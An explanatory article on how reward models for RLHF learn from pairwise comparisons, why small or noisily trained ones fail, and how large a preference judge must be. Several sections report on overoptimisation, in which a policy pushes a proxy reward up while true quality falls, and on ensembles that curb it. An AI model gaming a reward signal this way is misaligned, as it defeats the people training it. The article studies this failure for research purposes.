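# Why small reward models sometimes fail to train, and how large a learned preference judge must be

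## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and what counts as failure

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers that people tend to prefer. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turns a model trained to continue text into an assistant. RLHF generates hundreds of thousands of answers, too many to grade by hand, so people compare a limited number of answers two at a time, and the reward model learns from their choices how to score the rest. Some papers call it a preference model. The broader term preference judge covers any trained model that picks the better of two answers, including models that evaluate both together instead of scoring each alone.

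The usual measure of a network's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. Reward models run from about 350 million parameters to 70 billion, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), and the larger ones generally do better on unfamiliar material. Small ones are still attractive because they cost less to run and an experimenter can train dozens of them. But some small reward models never do better than guessing, and others learn something other than the preference. The cause may be the size of the network, the quality of the comparisons or a poor training setting.

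### From language model to reward model

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes for each one a hidden state, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers that encodes the text up to that point. Its final layer converts the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, engineers usually replace that layer with a small linear layer, called the score head, that outputs a single score, as *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes. The score is r = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state after the last token of the answer, w is a list of weights and b is an offset.

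The rest of the network keeps what it learned in pretraining, but the score head usually starts untrained. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI experiment on summaries of Reddit posts and drew the head's initial weights at random. The score before training is therefore a random mixture of the values in the hidden state. A number called the seed fixes this draw and other random choices, such as the order of the data.

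A reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. In each small training update, the network scores both answers of every pair in a batch, and a formula called the loss measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to shift each parameter, and the learning rate scales the shift. One pass through all the pairs is an epoch. Huang and colleagues trained for one epoch on 92,858 pairs, in batches of 64 and with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which comes to about 1,450 updates. The usual test is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, where guessing gives 50%.

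### The pairwise loss and its gradient

The formula goes back to a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in a few lines. Give each answer a hidden strength p greater than zero, and let the chance that a judge prefers answer i to answer j be pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Strengths must be positive and scores need not be, so write p = eʳ. Dividing top and bottom by e to the power rᵢ gives

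P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. The offset b cancels, and a score of 4 means nothing until there is another score to set beside it. The useful quantity is the score margin d, the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one.

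Training looks for the parameters that make the labellers' recorded choices most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum, so each pair contributes the pairwise loss

L(d) = −ln σ(d) = ln(1 + e^−d).

This is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Its slope with respect to the margin is σ(d) − 1. At a margin of zero the loss is ln 2, about 0.693, and the slope has size 0.5. That value of 0.693 is the chance loss, the loss of a network that gives both answers the same score. The second derivative at zero is ¼, so for small margins

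L(d) ≈ ln 2 − d/2 + d²/8.

A newly initialized score head produces margins that are positive as often as negative, so the d/2 terms cancel on average, leaving the d²/8 terms to raise the loss. If the margins have a standard deviation of 1, the run starts at a loss of about 0.81. Training can lower that to 0.69 just by shrinking the margins towards zero, without the network learning anything about which answer is better.

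Three invented pairs show how the loss shares out the work:

| Pair | Preferred score | Rejected score | Margin d | σ(d) | Loss | Size of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| C | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.182 | 1.701 | 0.818 |

The network ranks two of the three pairs correctly, but its mean loss is 0.824, which is worse than chance. Pair C, the one it gets confidently wrong, accounts for more than half of the total gradient on the margins. Pair A, which it already ranks correctly and confidently, accounts for 8%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes this weighting as a form of implicit hard-example mining.

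The size of a parameter update also depends on how differently the network represents the two answers. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the full gradient as (σ(d) − 1) times the gradient of the score difference. For the weights of the score head, the gradient's size is (1 − σ(d)) times the distance between the two answers' hidden states. For the rest of the network, under a smoothness assumption, that distance sets an upper limit on the gradient's size. Two answers that the network represents almost identically therefore produce almost no update, however wrong the ranking. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the reasoning pairs, where one answer may differ from the other by a single logical error, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. When Xie and colleagues rescaled each pair's loss to compensate, models of 2 and 3 billion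 parameters improved, with gains of more than 5% on reasoning.

### What the score is for

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n answers from a language model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning instead uses the scores to change the language model itself, which the literature then calls the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty, so that the policy maximises r − β·KL, where r is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and is zero if nothing has changed. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. Huang and colleagues set β to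 0.05, so a divergence of 20 subtracts one point from the score.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is only an approximation, and optimising hard against it exploits its errors. Overoptimisation means pushing the score up so far that true quality falls. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the divergence reached about 50 and 85. The penalised reward was higher than in their other runs, but GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the summaries from these two runs to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

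Having people measure true quality at every step is expensive, so many experimenters use a large reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of human labellers. They train a smaller proxy reward model on its labels, optimise against the proxy and track the gold score.

### Why the signal is weak

Labellers disagree with one another. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions. It models this noise by randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers with probability p.

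Suppose p is 25%. A network that knew the true preference in every pair would match 75% of the labels, and none could expect to do better. Nor would it pay to be certain, since every flipped pair would then cost a great deal. The loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.75, at a margin of ln 3 or about 1.10, and its value there is

−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 ≈ 0.562.

With one label in four flipped, a perfect network has a loss of 0.562, only 0.131 below the chance loss of 0.693. Early improvements are even smaller. A network that gets 60% of the labels right, with the same well-chosen confidence on every pair, has a loss of 0.673, and at 52% the loss is 0.692. The loss also varies from batch to batch. Even for the perfect network, each pair has a loss of either 0.288 or 1.386, depending on whether its label is flipped, and the average over 64 pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.06. That is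 nearly half the gap between chance and perfect performance, so real learning can be hard to see in a raw training curve. Flipped labels also weaken the gradient. At a margin of zero, every pair contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.5, but one in four points the wrong way, which reduces the average to 0.25.

A flip rate of 25% is somewhat pessimistic given those agreement figures. If two labellers err independently and equally often, 73% agreement implies that each is wrong about 16% of the time, which caps accuracy at 84% and puts the lowest possible loss near 0.44. Real labellers also disagree more often on close pairs than on others.

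Randomly flipping labels shrinks the best margin but doesn't reverse it, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Shen and colleagues trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets and concluded that accuracy holds up until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped, while the predicted probabilities cluster around 0.5. With 30% flipped, their 350-million-parameter model kept between 88.6% and 95.0% of its best accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gets 50% right. If the best accuracy were 65%, keeping 88.6% of it would leave 57.6%, which is about half the original advantage over guessing. The lowest figure, 78.9%, came from a 7-billion-parameter model, so these results don't suggest that small models are more fragile. That model was trained on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, whose labels Shen and colleagues suspect were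 noisier to begin with. If 25% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, flipping 30% at random leaves 40% wrong.

Noise also makes weak learning hard to detect. On n independent test pairs, the accuracy of a network that guesses varies around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. A result of 52% falls outside the usual 95% band only if 1.96 × 0.5/√n is at most 0.02, which requires about 2,400 pairs. On 500 pairs, the band runs from 45.6% to 54.4%. Even with 2,400 pairs, a network whose true accuracy is 52% would score above the band only about half of the time. Detecting it in four tests out of five takes about 4,900 pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the general formula for such calculations, and *evalci* (2026) warns that a two-point gap between two models on a few thousand items is often noise. Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, so datasets with many answers per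 prompt need more pairs. Flipped test labels also shrink the margin above 50%. A flip rate of 25% halves it, so a network that is right about the true preference 54% of the time scores 52%.

### Five results that go by the name of failure

When someone reports that a reward model did not converge, the phrase may refer to any of five outcomes, and they have different causes.

The plainest failure is a training loss that stays at chance. If held-out accuracy is also indistinguishable from 50%, this is a near-chance run, as happened with networks below 3 million parameters in experiments with simulated labellers. To diagnose the failure, one can look at the margins and at the training loss, averaged over enough batches to smooth out noise. If the margins are all close to zero, the network is giving everything about the same score. Wide margins unrelated to the labels put the loss above 0.693.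 Another useful test is to train repeatedly on the same fifty pairs. If the network cannot memorise even those, the learning rate or the code is probably faulty, and more data will not help. The gradient found by Xie and colleagues suggests one way size could matter here. When a small network's hidden states barely distinguish two answers, the gradient that would teach it to distinguish them better is also small. Shen and colleagues found that choosing pairs of dissimilar answers often helped their 350-million-parameter model and made little difference from 1 billion parameters upwards, which fits this explanation, though they did not test the mechanism.

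When a reward model overfits, its training loss keeps falling while its held-out accuracy stays flat or drops, so overfitting is visible only when the two are compared. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) deliberately trained reward models built on a 1-billion-parameter language model for three epochs. Held-out loss and accuracy were best after the first epoch, but training loss fell sharply at the start of each later one, as the models were trained again on pairs they had already seen. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a commercial language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second epoch. Training for one epoch is the most common practice, according to Lambert, and overfitting is the reason.

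Held-out loss is worth recording alongside held-out accuracy because it can reveal overconfidence that accuracy misses. If 25% of labels are flipped, a network that ranks every pair correctly, always by a margin of 3, still scores 75%. But its loss is 0.80, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both responses equal probability. A calibration check also shows the overconfidence, because the network assigns a probability of about 95% to each of its choices and only 75% of them agree with the labels.

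A third kind of problem appears only when someone repeats the run with different seeds. If two seeds end at 66% and two at 50%, the mean of 58% describes none of them, so the individual results belong in the report. The spread can also be small. Across four seeds, the overall validation accuracy of the reward models that Huang and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Their average scores varied far more, by 0.9 to 2.4 points, but a constant shift is harmless, unlike a change in the margin between two responses' scores. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports on ten reward models trained under identical conditions. On a scale from 1 to 20, the variance of the margin averaged 2.37 for chat pairs and only 0.09 for reasoning pairs. Comparing seeds on accuracy alone can miss such disagreement. The 25 reward models in *Helping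 or Herding?* (2023) were almost equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data, more so when the underlying language models came from different pretraining seeds.

Sometimes the network learns a surface cue that merely accompanies the preference. Ordinary held-out accuracy cannot reveal this, because the cue works on the held-out pairs too. If a cue points to the preferred answer in 60% of pairs, a network that uses only that cue will score 60%. Splitting the test set by whether the cue and the preference agree exposes the problem, since the network will score 100% where they agree and 0% where they conflict. Length is the best-known cue, though longer answers are sometimes better. Verhoeven and colleagues found others. In one dataset, with answers from 21 language models, the identity of the model that wrote an answer had the strongest influence on what the reward models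 memorised. The reward models also generalised readily to answers that comply with a request, but had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a refusal. A second test is to change only the cue. In experiments that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews, reward models gave the same answer a higher score when it carried a higher stated confidence.

In the last outcome, the reward model has high accuracy but its scores are useless for training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also needs them to be far enough apart. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is slow when reward variance is low, that is, when the answers a policy is likely to write all get nearly the same score. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −⅓. They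 also built an artificial extreme case by squeezing their gold reward model's scores together without changing their order. On a common scale, this reward model had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. A trained reward model with 66% accuracy on the policy's own answers had a variance of 0.630, and in the early epochs it raised the gold score of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy considerably faster. Accuracy still mattered. Training with a publicly available reward model that had high variance and poor accuracy raised that model's own score the most, but true quality did not rise to match. Variance has to be measured on answers from the particular policy being trained, since a reward model that separates one policy's answers may not separate another's. The spread of scores doesn't matter for best-of-n, which uses only their order.

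A score can also fail later, through overoptimisation, and the figures from reward-model training may not predict this. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) includes separate optimisation runs against several 44-million-parameter reward models. The model with the highest validation loss did not suffer overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did. Detecting overoptimisation requires running the optimisation and tracking the gold score, or fresh human comparisons, as the policy moves away from its starting point.

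## Experiments with simulated labellers, from 3 million to 4 billion parameters

Finding out how small a reward model can be requires dozens of training runs that differ only in size. A gold reward model can label enough pairs for all of them, and the experimenter can choose how much noise to add to the labels. If the experimenter adds none, carelessness and disagreement between human labellers can't explain a failed run.

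Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this setup at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) to measure overoptimisation. Failed training runs were a side issue, and most of the information about them is in the footnotes.

### Two failed runs and a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project to make language models follow instructions. It scored pairs of answers from a language model, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as preferred, however small the difference. The team also tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier. This process produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 10% were held out for testing. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and used the GPT-3 architecture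 with a score head. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* lists a batch size of 64, so one pass through the remaining 90,000 pairs takes about 1,400 updates.

Gao and colleagues also trained two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, but excluded them because they ended with near-chance accuracy and did not fit the trend of the others. In the footnote, they give neither the models' exact sizes nor the number of seeds, and they don't mention trying another learning rate. The test set of 10,000 pairs was large enough to reveal even weak learning, since random guessing would score between 49% and 51% in 19 tests out of 20.

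A second kind of failure affected reward models of every size. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their loss was barely better than chance, and optimising against them did little for the gold score. Above 2,000, all sizes improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models did not pass the threshold substantially earlier, although one might expect a large pretrained network to need fewer examples because it already represents more of what distinguishes a good answer from a bad one.

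Two thousand pairs in batches of 64 are only 31 updates, so perhaps the small runs simply stopped too soon. Gao and colleagues checked this by going through the same 2,000 pairs four times. They compared the result with a single pass through 8,000 pairs, which takes the same number of updates:

| Training data | Updates | Validation loss | Improvement on chance loss | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
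| 2,000 pairs, one pass | 31 | 0.6861 | 0.0070 | 56% |
| 2,000 pairs, four passes | 125 | 0.6839 | 0.0093 | 57% |
| 8,000 pairs, one pass | 125 | 0.6549 | 0.0383 | 64% |

The losses are averages over reward models of different sizes. The last column converts each loss into the accuracy of a hypothetical judge with the same, well-chosen confidence on every pair. Quadrupling the updates on the same pairs barely changed the loss and left the gold score unchanged. For the same number of updates, fresh pairs gave about four times as much improvement as repeated pairs. Near the threshold, then, the runs were limited by the number of different examples.

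This control doesn't explain the two excluded models. The paper plots their losses beside those of the proxies trained on 90,000 pairs. If the two models were trained on the same data, they had 45 times as much as the threshold requires.

In another footnote, Gao and colleagues warn that the threshold's independence from size contradicts some of their other internal findings, which they don't describe, and could be an artefact of this setup. Averaging could also hide a split between runs that learned and runs that did not, because many of the plotted results combine several seeds and the losses in the table combine several sizes.

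### How size changes the rise and fall of the gold score

Most of the paper concerns the reward models that did train. Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. For best-of-n, the divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers thus gives a divergence of 5.9 and a d of 2.4. If R is the gold score, counted from zero at the start, the formulas that fitted the experiments were

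R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to d = 5, or about 200 billion answers, so nobody sampling a realistic number would see the score fall. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β times that distance. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, and the team does not expect it to hold for very small d.

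The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For best-of-n, both α and β changed. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for all sizes and only β changed. As reward models grew, β fell, which Gao and colleagues interpret as growing robustness to answers unlike those in the training data. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then fit a new experiment that went up to n = 60,000.

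In these experiments, each increase in reward model size between 3 million and 3 billion parameters made the score somewhat safer to optimise, and there was no size at which the models suddenly started to work. More data also helped. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss, and they found weak evidence for this. The fitted curves don't show where the trend breaks down, because the two models that broke it are not in the fit.

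The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" from the paper illustrates this process. Among ten answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's top choice was one about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model's scores count as correct only because the experimenters made them the standard, and a proxy that learned the gold model's preferences perfectly would also rate the pothole above the sponge.

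### Noisy labels and ensembles of five seeds

After Gao summarised the paper on a forum, a reader asked whether ten reward models of 10 million parameters each would do better than one of 100 million. Gao guessed that naive ensembling would do "a lot worse", but admitted having little experience with it.

A year later, Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, though without that exact comparison. They rebuilt the experiment with openly available models. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. The labels in one version of the dataset matched the gold scores exactly. In the other version, the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. The proxies trained on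 10,000 demonstrations of good answers before learning from comparisons.

Reward-model training then ran for five epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Repeated epochs led to overfitting in InstructGPT, but here the trained reward models reached 60% to 75% validation accuracy. If 25% of the validation labels were also flipped, a perfect reward model would score 75%. The listed batch size is 32, but an epoch took 359 updates, which implies about 128 pairs per update, possibly because four processors each handled a batch of 32. Five epochs come to about 1,800 updates, not far from the 1,400 in Gao's main experiment.

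For each ensemble, Coste and colleagues trained five copies of the same pretrained network on the same data, changing only the seed. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose one answer scores 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, while a second scores 1.2 from all five models. The mean ranks the first answer higher, by 1.4 to 1.2. The minimum ranks the second higher, by 1.2 to 0.9, and so does the variance rule with λ = 0.5, by 1.2 to 1.08. A policy that has found a weakness in one reward model therefore gains less from it under the minimum or the variance rule than under the mean.

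With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% when labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter were wrong. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did overoptimise with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced its performance. Larger proxies still did better, and ensembles improved on single models at every size, so the benefits of size and ensembling add together.

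In the appendices, validation losses for 44-million-parameter models trained with different seeds stayed close together throughout training. For the 7-million-parameter models, the comparisons between policies are more informative. With noisy labels and best-of-n, the answers chosen by the variance rule beat those chosen by single 7-million-parameter models 61.3% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points across the five opponents. At 1.3 billion parameters the figures were 73.8% and 0.8 points. If one of the five 7-million-parameter models had been near chance, the ensemble should have beaten it much more often than it beat the others, and if all five had been near chance, combining them should not have helped. These results show no sign of a split between runs that learn and runs that don't, though five seeds could easily miss a failure that affects one run in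 ten.

The variance among the five scores started much higher with 25% of labels flipped than with clean labels, and it grew about two and a half times more when a policy optimised the mean. With the variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%.

Very little randomness may be enough to produce useful disagreement between reward scores. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained one 1.3-billion-parameter network with three score heads and used the lowest of the three scores. Judged by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, it did about as well as three separate reward models, with one epoch of training instead of three. The heads share all the layers below them, so their different starting weights must account for much of the protection against overoptimisation.

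### The 2026 law for the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found a clean rule for reward model size but not for the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a rule for data, predicting that the best gold-score gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons.

The argument treats optimisation as picking the best item from a pile. Suppose the gold scores of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m answers then scores about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, a quantity that grows very slowly. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they carry no information about any other answer. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed

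σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Limiting the KL divergence to K separately caps the gain at σ√(2K), and the lower of the two caps applies. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of pairs gets close to this cap. Comparing every pair among √(2M) answers gives their complete ranking, and picking the best relevant one gives a gain within a factor of about √2 of the cap when M and K are large. Random label noise changes the constants but not the form. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the cap by only 37%.

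To test the prediction, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, built on Qwen3, a family of open language models. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site and made 300 pairs of answers for each. The proxies chose among n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and the team recorded the highest average gold gain over all values of n. For each setting they fitted the curve a + b√(ln M) to the results from ten reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

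The curves fit closely, with an R² (the share of variation a curve accounts for) of 0.992 for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, 0.989 for the 1.7-billion one and 0.972 for the 4-billion one. For the noisy version, the team drew each label at random according to the gap between the two gold scores, which changed 33.6% of the labels. R² fell to 0.951 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.963 at 1.7 billion. The 4-billion-parameter proxy had no noisy run. This noise is milder than its rate suggests because most of the changed labels are on pairs with nearly equal gold scores, whereas Coste and colleagues simply mislabelled a quarter of the dataset.

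Curves proportional to M or √M fit far worse, with R² of 0.571 and 0.803 in the noise-free 0.6-billion-parameter case. A curve in ln M had an R² of 0.990 in that case, practically the same as √(ln M), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. No test on the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy could separate these two curves, but with clean labels the tests did favour √(ln M) at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. If they start and end at the same points, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. The experiments therefore support slow, roughly logarithmic growth much more firmly than they support √(ln M).

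A larger concern is that the runs with more data also had more updates and a wider variety of prompts, so the fit cannot separate the effects of the three. Each update used 600 comparisons, and each reward model saw its data once. The smallest run was therefore a single update on two prompts, and the largest was 500 updates on 1,000 prompts.

How well a reward model ranks answers after a single update is a poor guide to what it could learn from 600 comparisons. The team used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. At the first update, that estimate is just the gradient's own size, so nearly every parameter moves by the full learning rate, here 10⁻⁵, whether its gradient is large or small. The score head's initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, 2,000 times the learning rate, so one update barely changed them.

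Aouad and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and added prompts in a fixed order. If the starting weights were also the same, a run on 4,800 comparisons would match the first eight updates of the longest run, and they do call the models checkpoints in one caption. The ten points would then trace a single learning curve, and a high R² would mainly show that the curve is smooth. It would give little indication of how much the result might change with another seed or another choice of prompts.

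Gao's control was designed to separate a shortage of data from a shortage of updates, and its result gives the 2026 law some support. Extra passes over 2,000 pairs were nearly useless there, so perhaps the small runs here also lacked data more than updates. But Gao's smallest run in that comparison had 31 updates, while 2,000 comparisons in batches of 600 give only about three, so the conclusion may not hold for runs that short. Using smaller batches, or making several passes over the smallest datasets, would settle the question with little compute. The learning rate also needs checking, because Aouad and colleagues chose it in pilots with 75,000 comparisons, or 125 updates, and a run of one or two updates might do better with a higher rate.

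For the same reason, the study can neither confirm nor refute the threshold of 2,000 comparisons. The fitted curve has no flat stretch at the start, but at most three or four of the ten models fall in the range where Gao found one, and those were trained for only a handful of updates.

The proof also differs from the experiment. In the proof, nothing can be learned about an answer that appears in no comparison. All 128 test prompts in the experiment were new, so every measured gain came from generalisation, which the proof includes only through the overlap p. The proof does not cover networks that might be too small to learn, and the smallest proxy in the experiment had 200 times as many parameters as Gao's smallest successful proxy.

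Above 0.6 billion parameters, making a preference judge larger still improves the policy trained with it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to read two stories together and name the better one, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. They then used the judges to train a 4-billion-parameter policy to write stories. Among judges that answered directly, the policy's Elo rating, averaged over its five best snapshots, was 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion, so it kept rising even when the judge was larger than the policy. The 163-point gap between the smallest and largest of these judges means that the policy trained with the largest would win about 72% of comparisons against the policy trained with the smallest.

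A judge's accuracy was a less reliable guide than its size to how well it would teach. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before answering matched more of the gold labels at every size than judges that answered directly, but they produced the lower peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. A reasoning judge was also a better teacher when its training was stopped at 79.2% accuracy than when it reached 82.3%. Raychev and colleagues caution that the gold model came from the same family and answered directly, so its ratings may have favoured direct judges. A different, much larger model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from the direct judges 42 times, too narrow a lead to confirm the result.

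### What a floor near 3 million parameters means

The two smallest networks in Gao's experiment learned almost nothing from noise-free labels, of which they apparently had 90,000. Flipped labels weaken the gradient, as the arithmetic in the previous section shows, so the same training would probably have gone no better with human labels of the same kind. 3 million parameters therefore looks like an optimistic estimate of the minimum, at least for OpenAI's recipe.

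The labels are noise-free only in the sense that the answer with the higher gold score always wins. This rule gives a full-strength label even to two answers that the gold model rates almost equally, and their order may depend on details that only a network of 6 billion parameters picks up. A much smaller network can predict such labels no better than chance, although a copy of the gold model could reproduce all of them. Close pairs may therefore explain some of the apparent lack of capacity, and the two small networks might have learned something from a dataset with only clear differences in quality.

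Labels from a model could also make the task easier than labels from people would. The gold and proxy models in Gao's experiment share an architecture, so the proxy only has to imitate a fixed function that a similar network already computes. Human preferences may depend on facts and purposes that no network of this kind represents well. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason results from synthetic labels might not carry over to real ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether the floor is higher or lower for human labels, though the lack of noise in the synthetic labels and the shared architecture both suggest it is higher.

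The size of a small model depends heavily on whether one counts its embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary and can hold more parameters than the rest of the network. The 7-million-parameter proxies of Coste and colleagues came from the 14-million-parameter model in the Pythia family. EleutherAI's model card for a network of that size, *Pythia-14M-deduped*, lists only 1,189,888 parameters outside the embeddings, so the rest of the 7 million are essentially a lookup table.

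Gao and colleagues don't specify whether their parameter counts include the table. GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a 3-million-parameter model could include the table only if it used fewer than 60 numbers per token. Pythia's smallest model uses 128, and most language models use far more, so the published sizes probably leave the table out. Counted that way, the smallest proxies in the 2023 experiment were less than half the size of the smallest model that Gao and colleagues trained successfully, and may have been no bigger than the two that failed. They still learned enough that five of them together outperformed each one alone, even though a quarter of their training labels were wrong.

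Several things could explain the difference. Coste's team first trained its proxies on demonstrations, a step that Gao and colleagues describe only for their policies, and then trained them on the comparisons for five epochs. The prompts, answers, gold model and pretraining also differed, and pretraining determines what a small network can represent before it sees any comparisons. Gao and colleagues list one learning-rate multiplier for all their reward models, but a learning rate that suits a billion parameters may be wrong for two million. Repeating the two failed runs with several learning rates and seeds would show whether these networks were too small or badly trained. The published evidence for a minimum size near 3 million parameters is two failed runs with one training setup, and a network with about 1.2 million parameters outside its embeddings has since learned from noisier labels.

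## Judges of summaries, and a 1-billion-parameter model that only partly learned

A gold reward model always ranks the same pair the same way, but people often disagree. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) hired labellers to compare short summaries of Reddit posts and collected 64,832 comparisons. Two labellers who judged the same training pair agreed 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per pair to cover more pairs. Removing the less confident labels made the reward models less accurate, and removing the labellers with the lowest agreement rates didn't improve them.

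### A steady slope from 160 million to 13 billion parameters

The team trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, using 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the parameter count raised validation accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1. Doubling the model's size therefore improved accuracy about as much as tripling the data.

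The sizes span 6.3 doublings, or about 11 points of accuracy. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was nearly as accurate as a single labeller. If the largest model reached 72%, the rate at which labellers agree, the slope implies an accuracy of about 60% for the smallest, well above chance. Extended to smaller models, the line crosses 50% at around 3 million parameters, the size below which Gao and colleagues' two models failed. The match is probably a coincidence, because changing the assumed top accuracy by two points in either direction moves the crossing to somewhere between 1 and 6 million, and a real curve would level off as it approached 50%.

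Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates and between 3 and 10 seeds for their reward models, then kept the model that did best on development data, because they had found that the order of the data and the initial score head both affected the result. For their main reward models, they used a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 1.3 billion parameters and a third of that, 5 × 10⁻⁶, at 6.7 billion.

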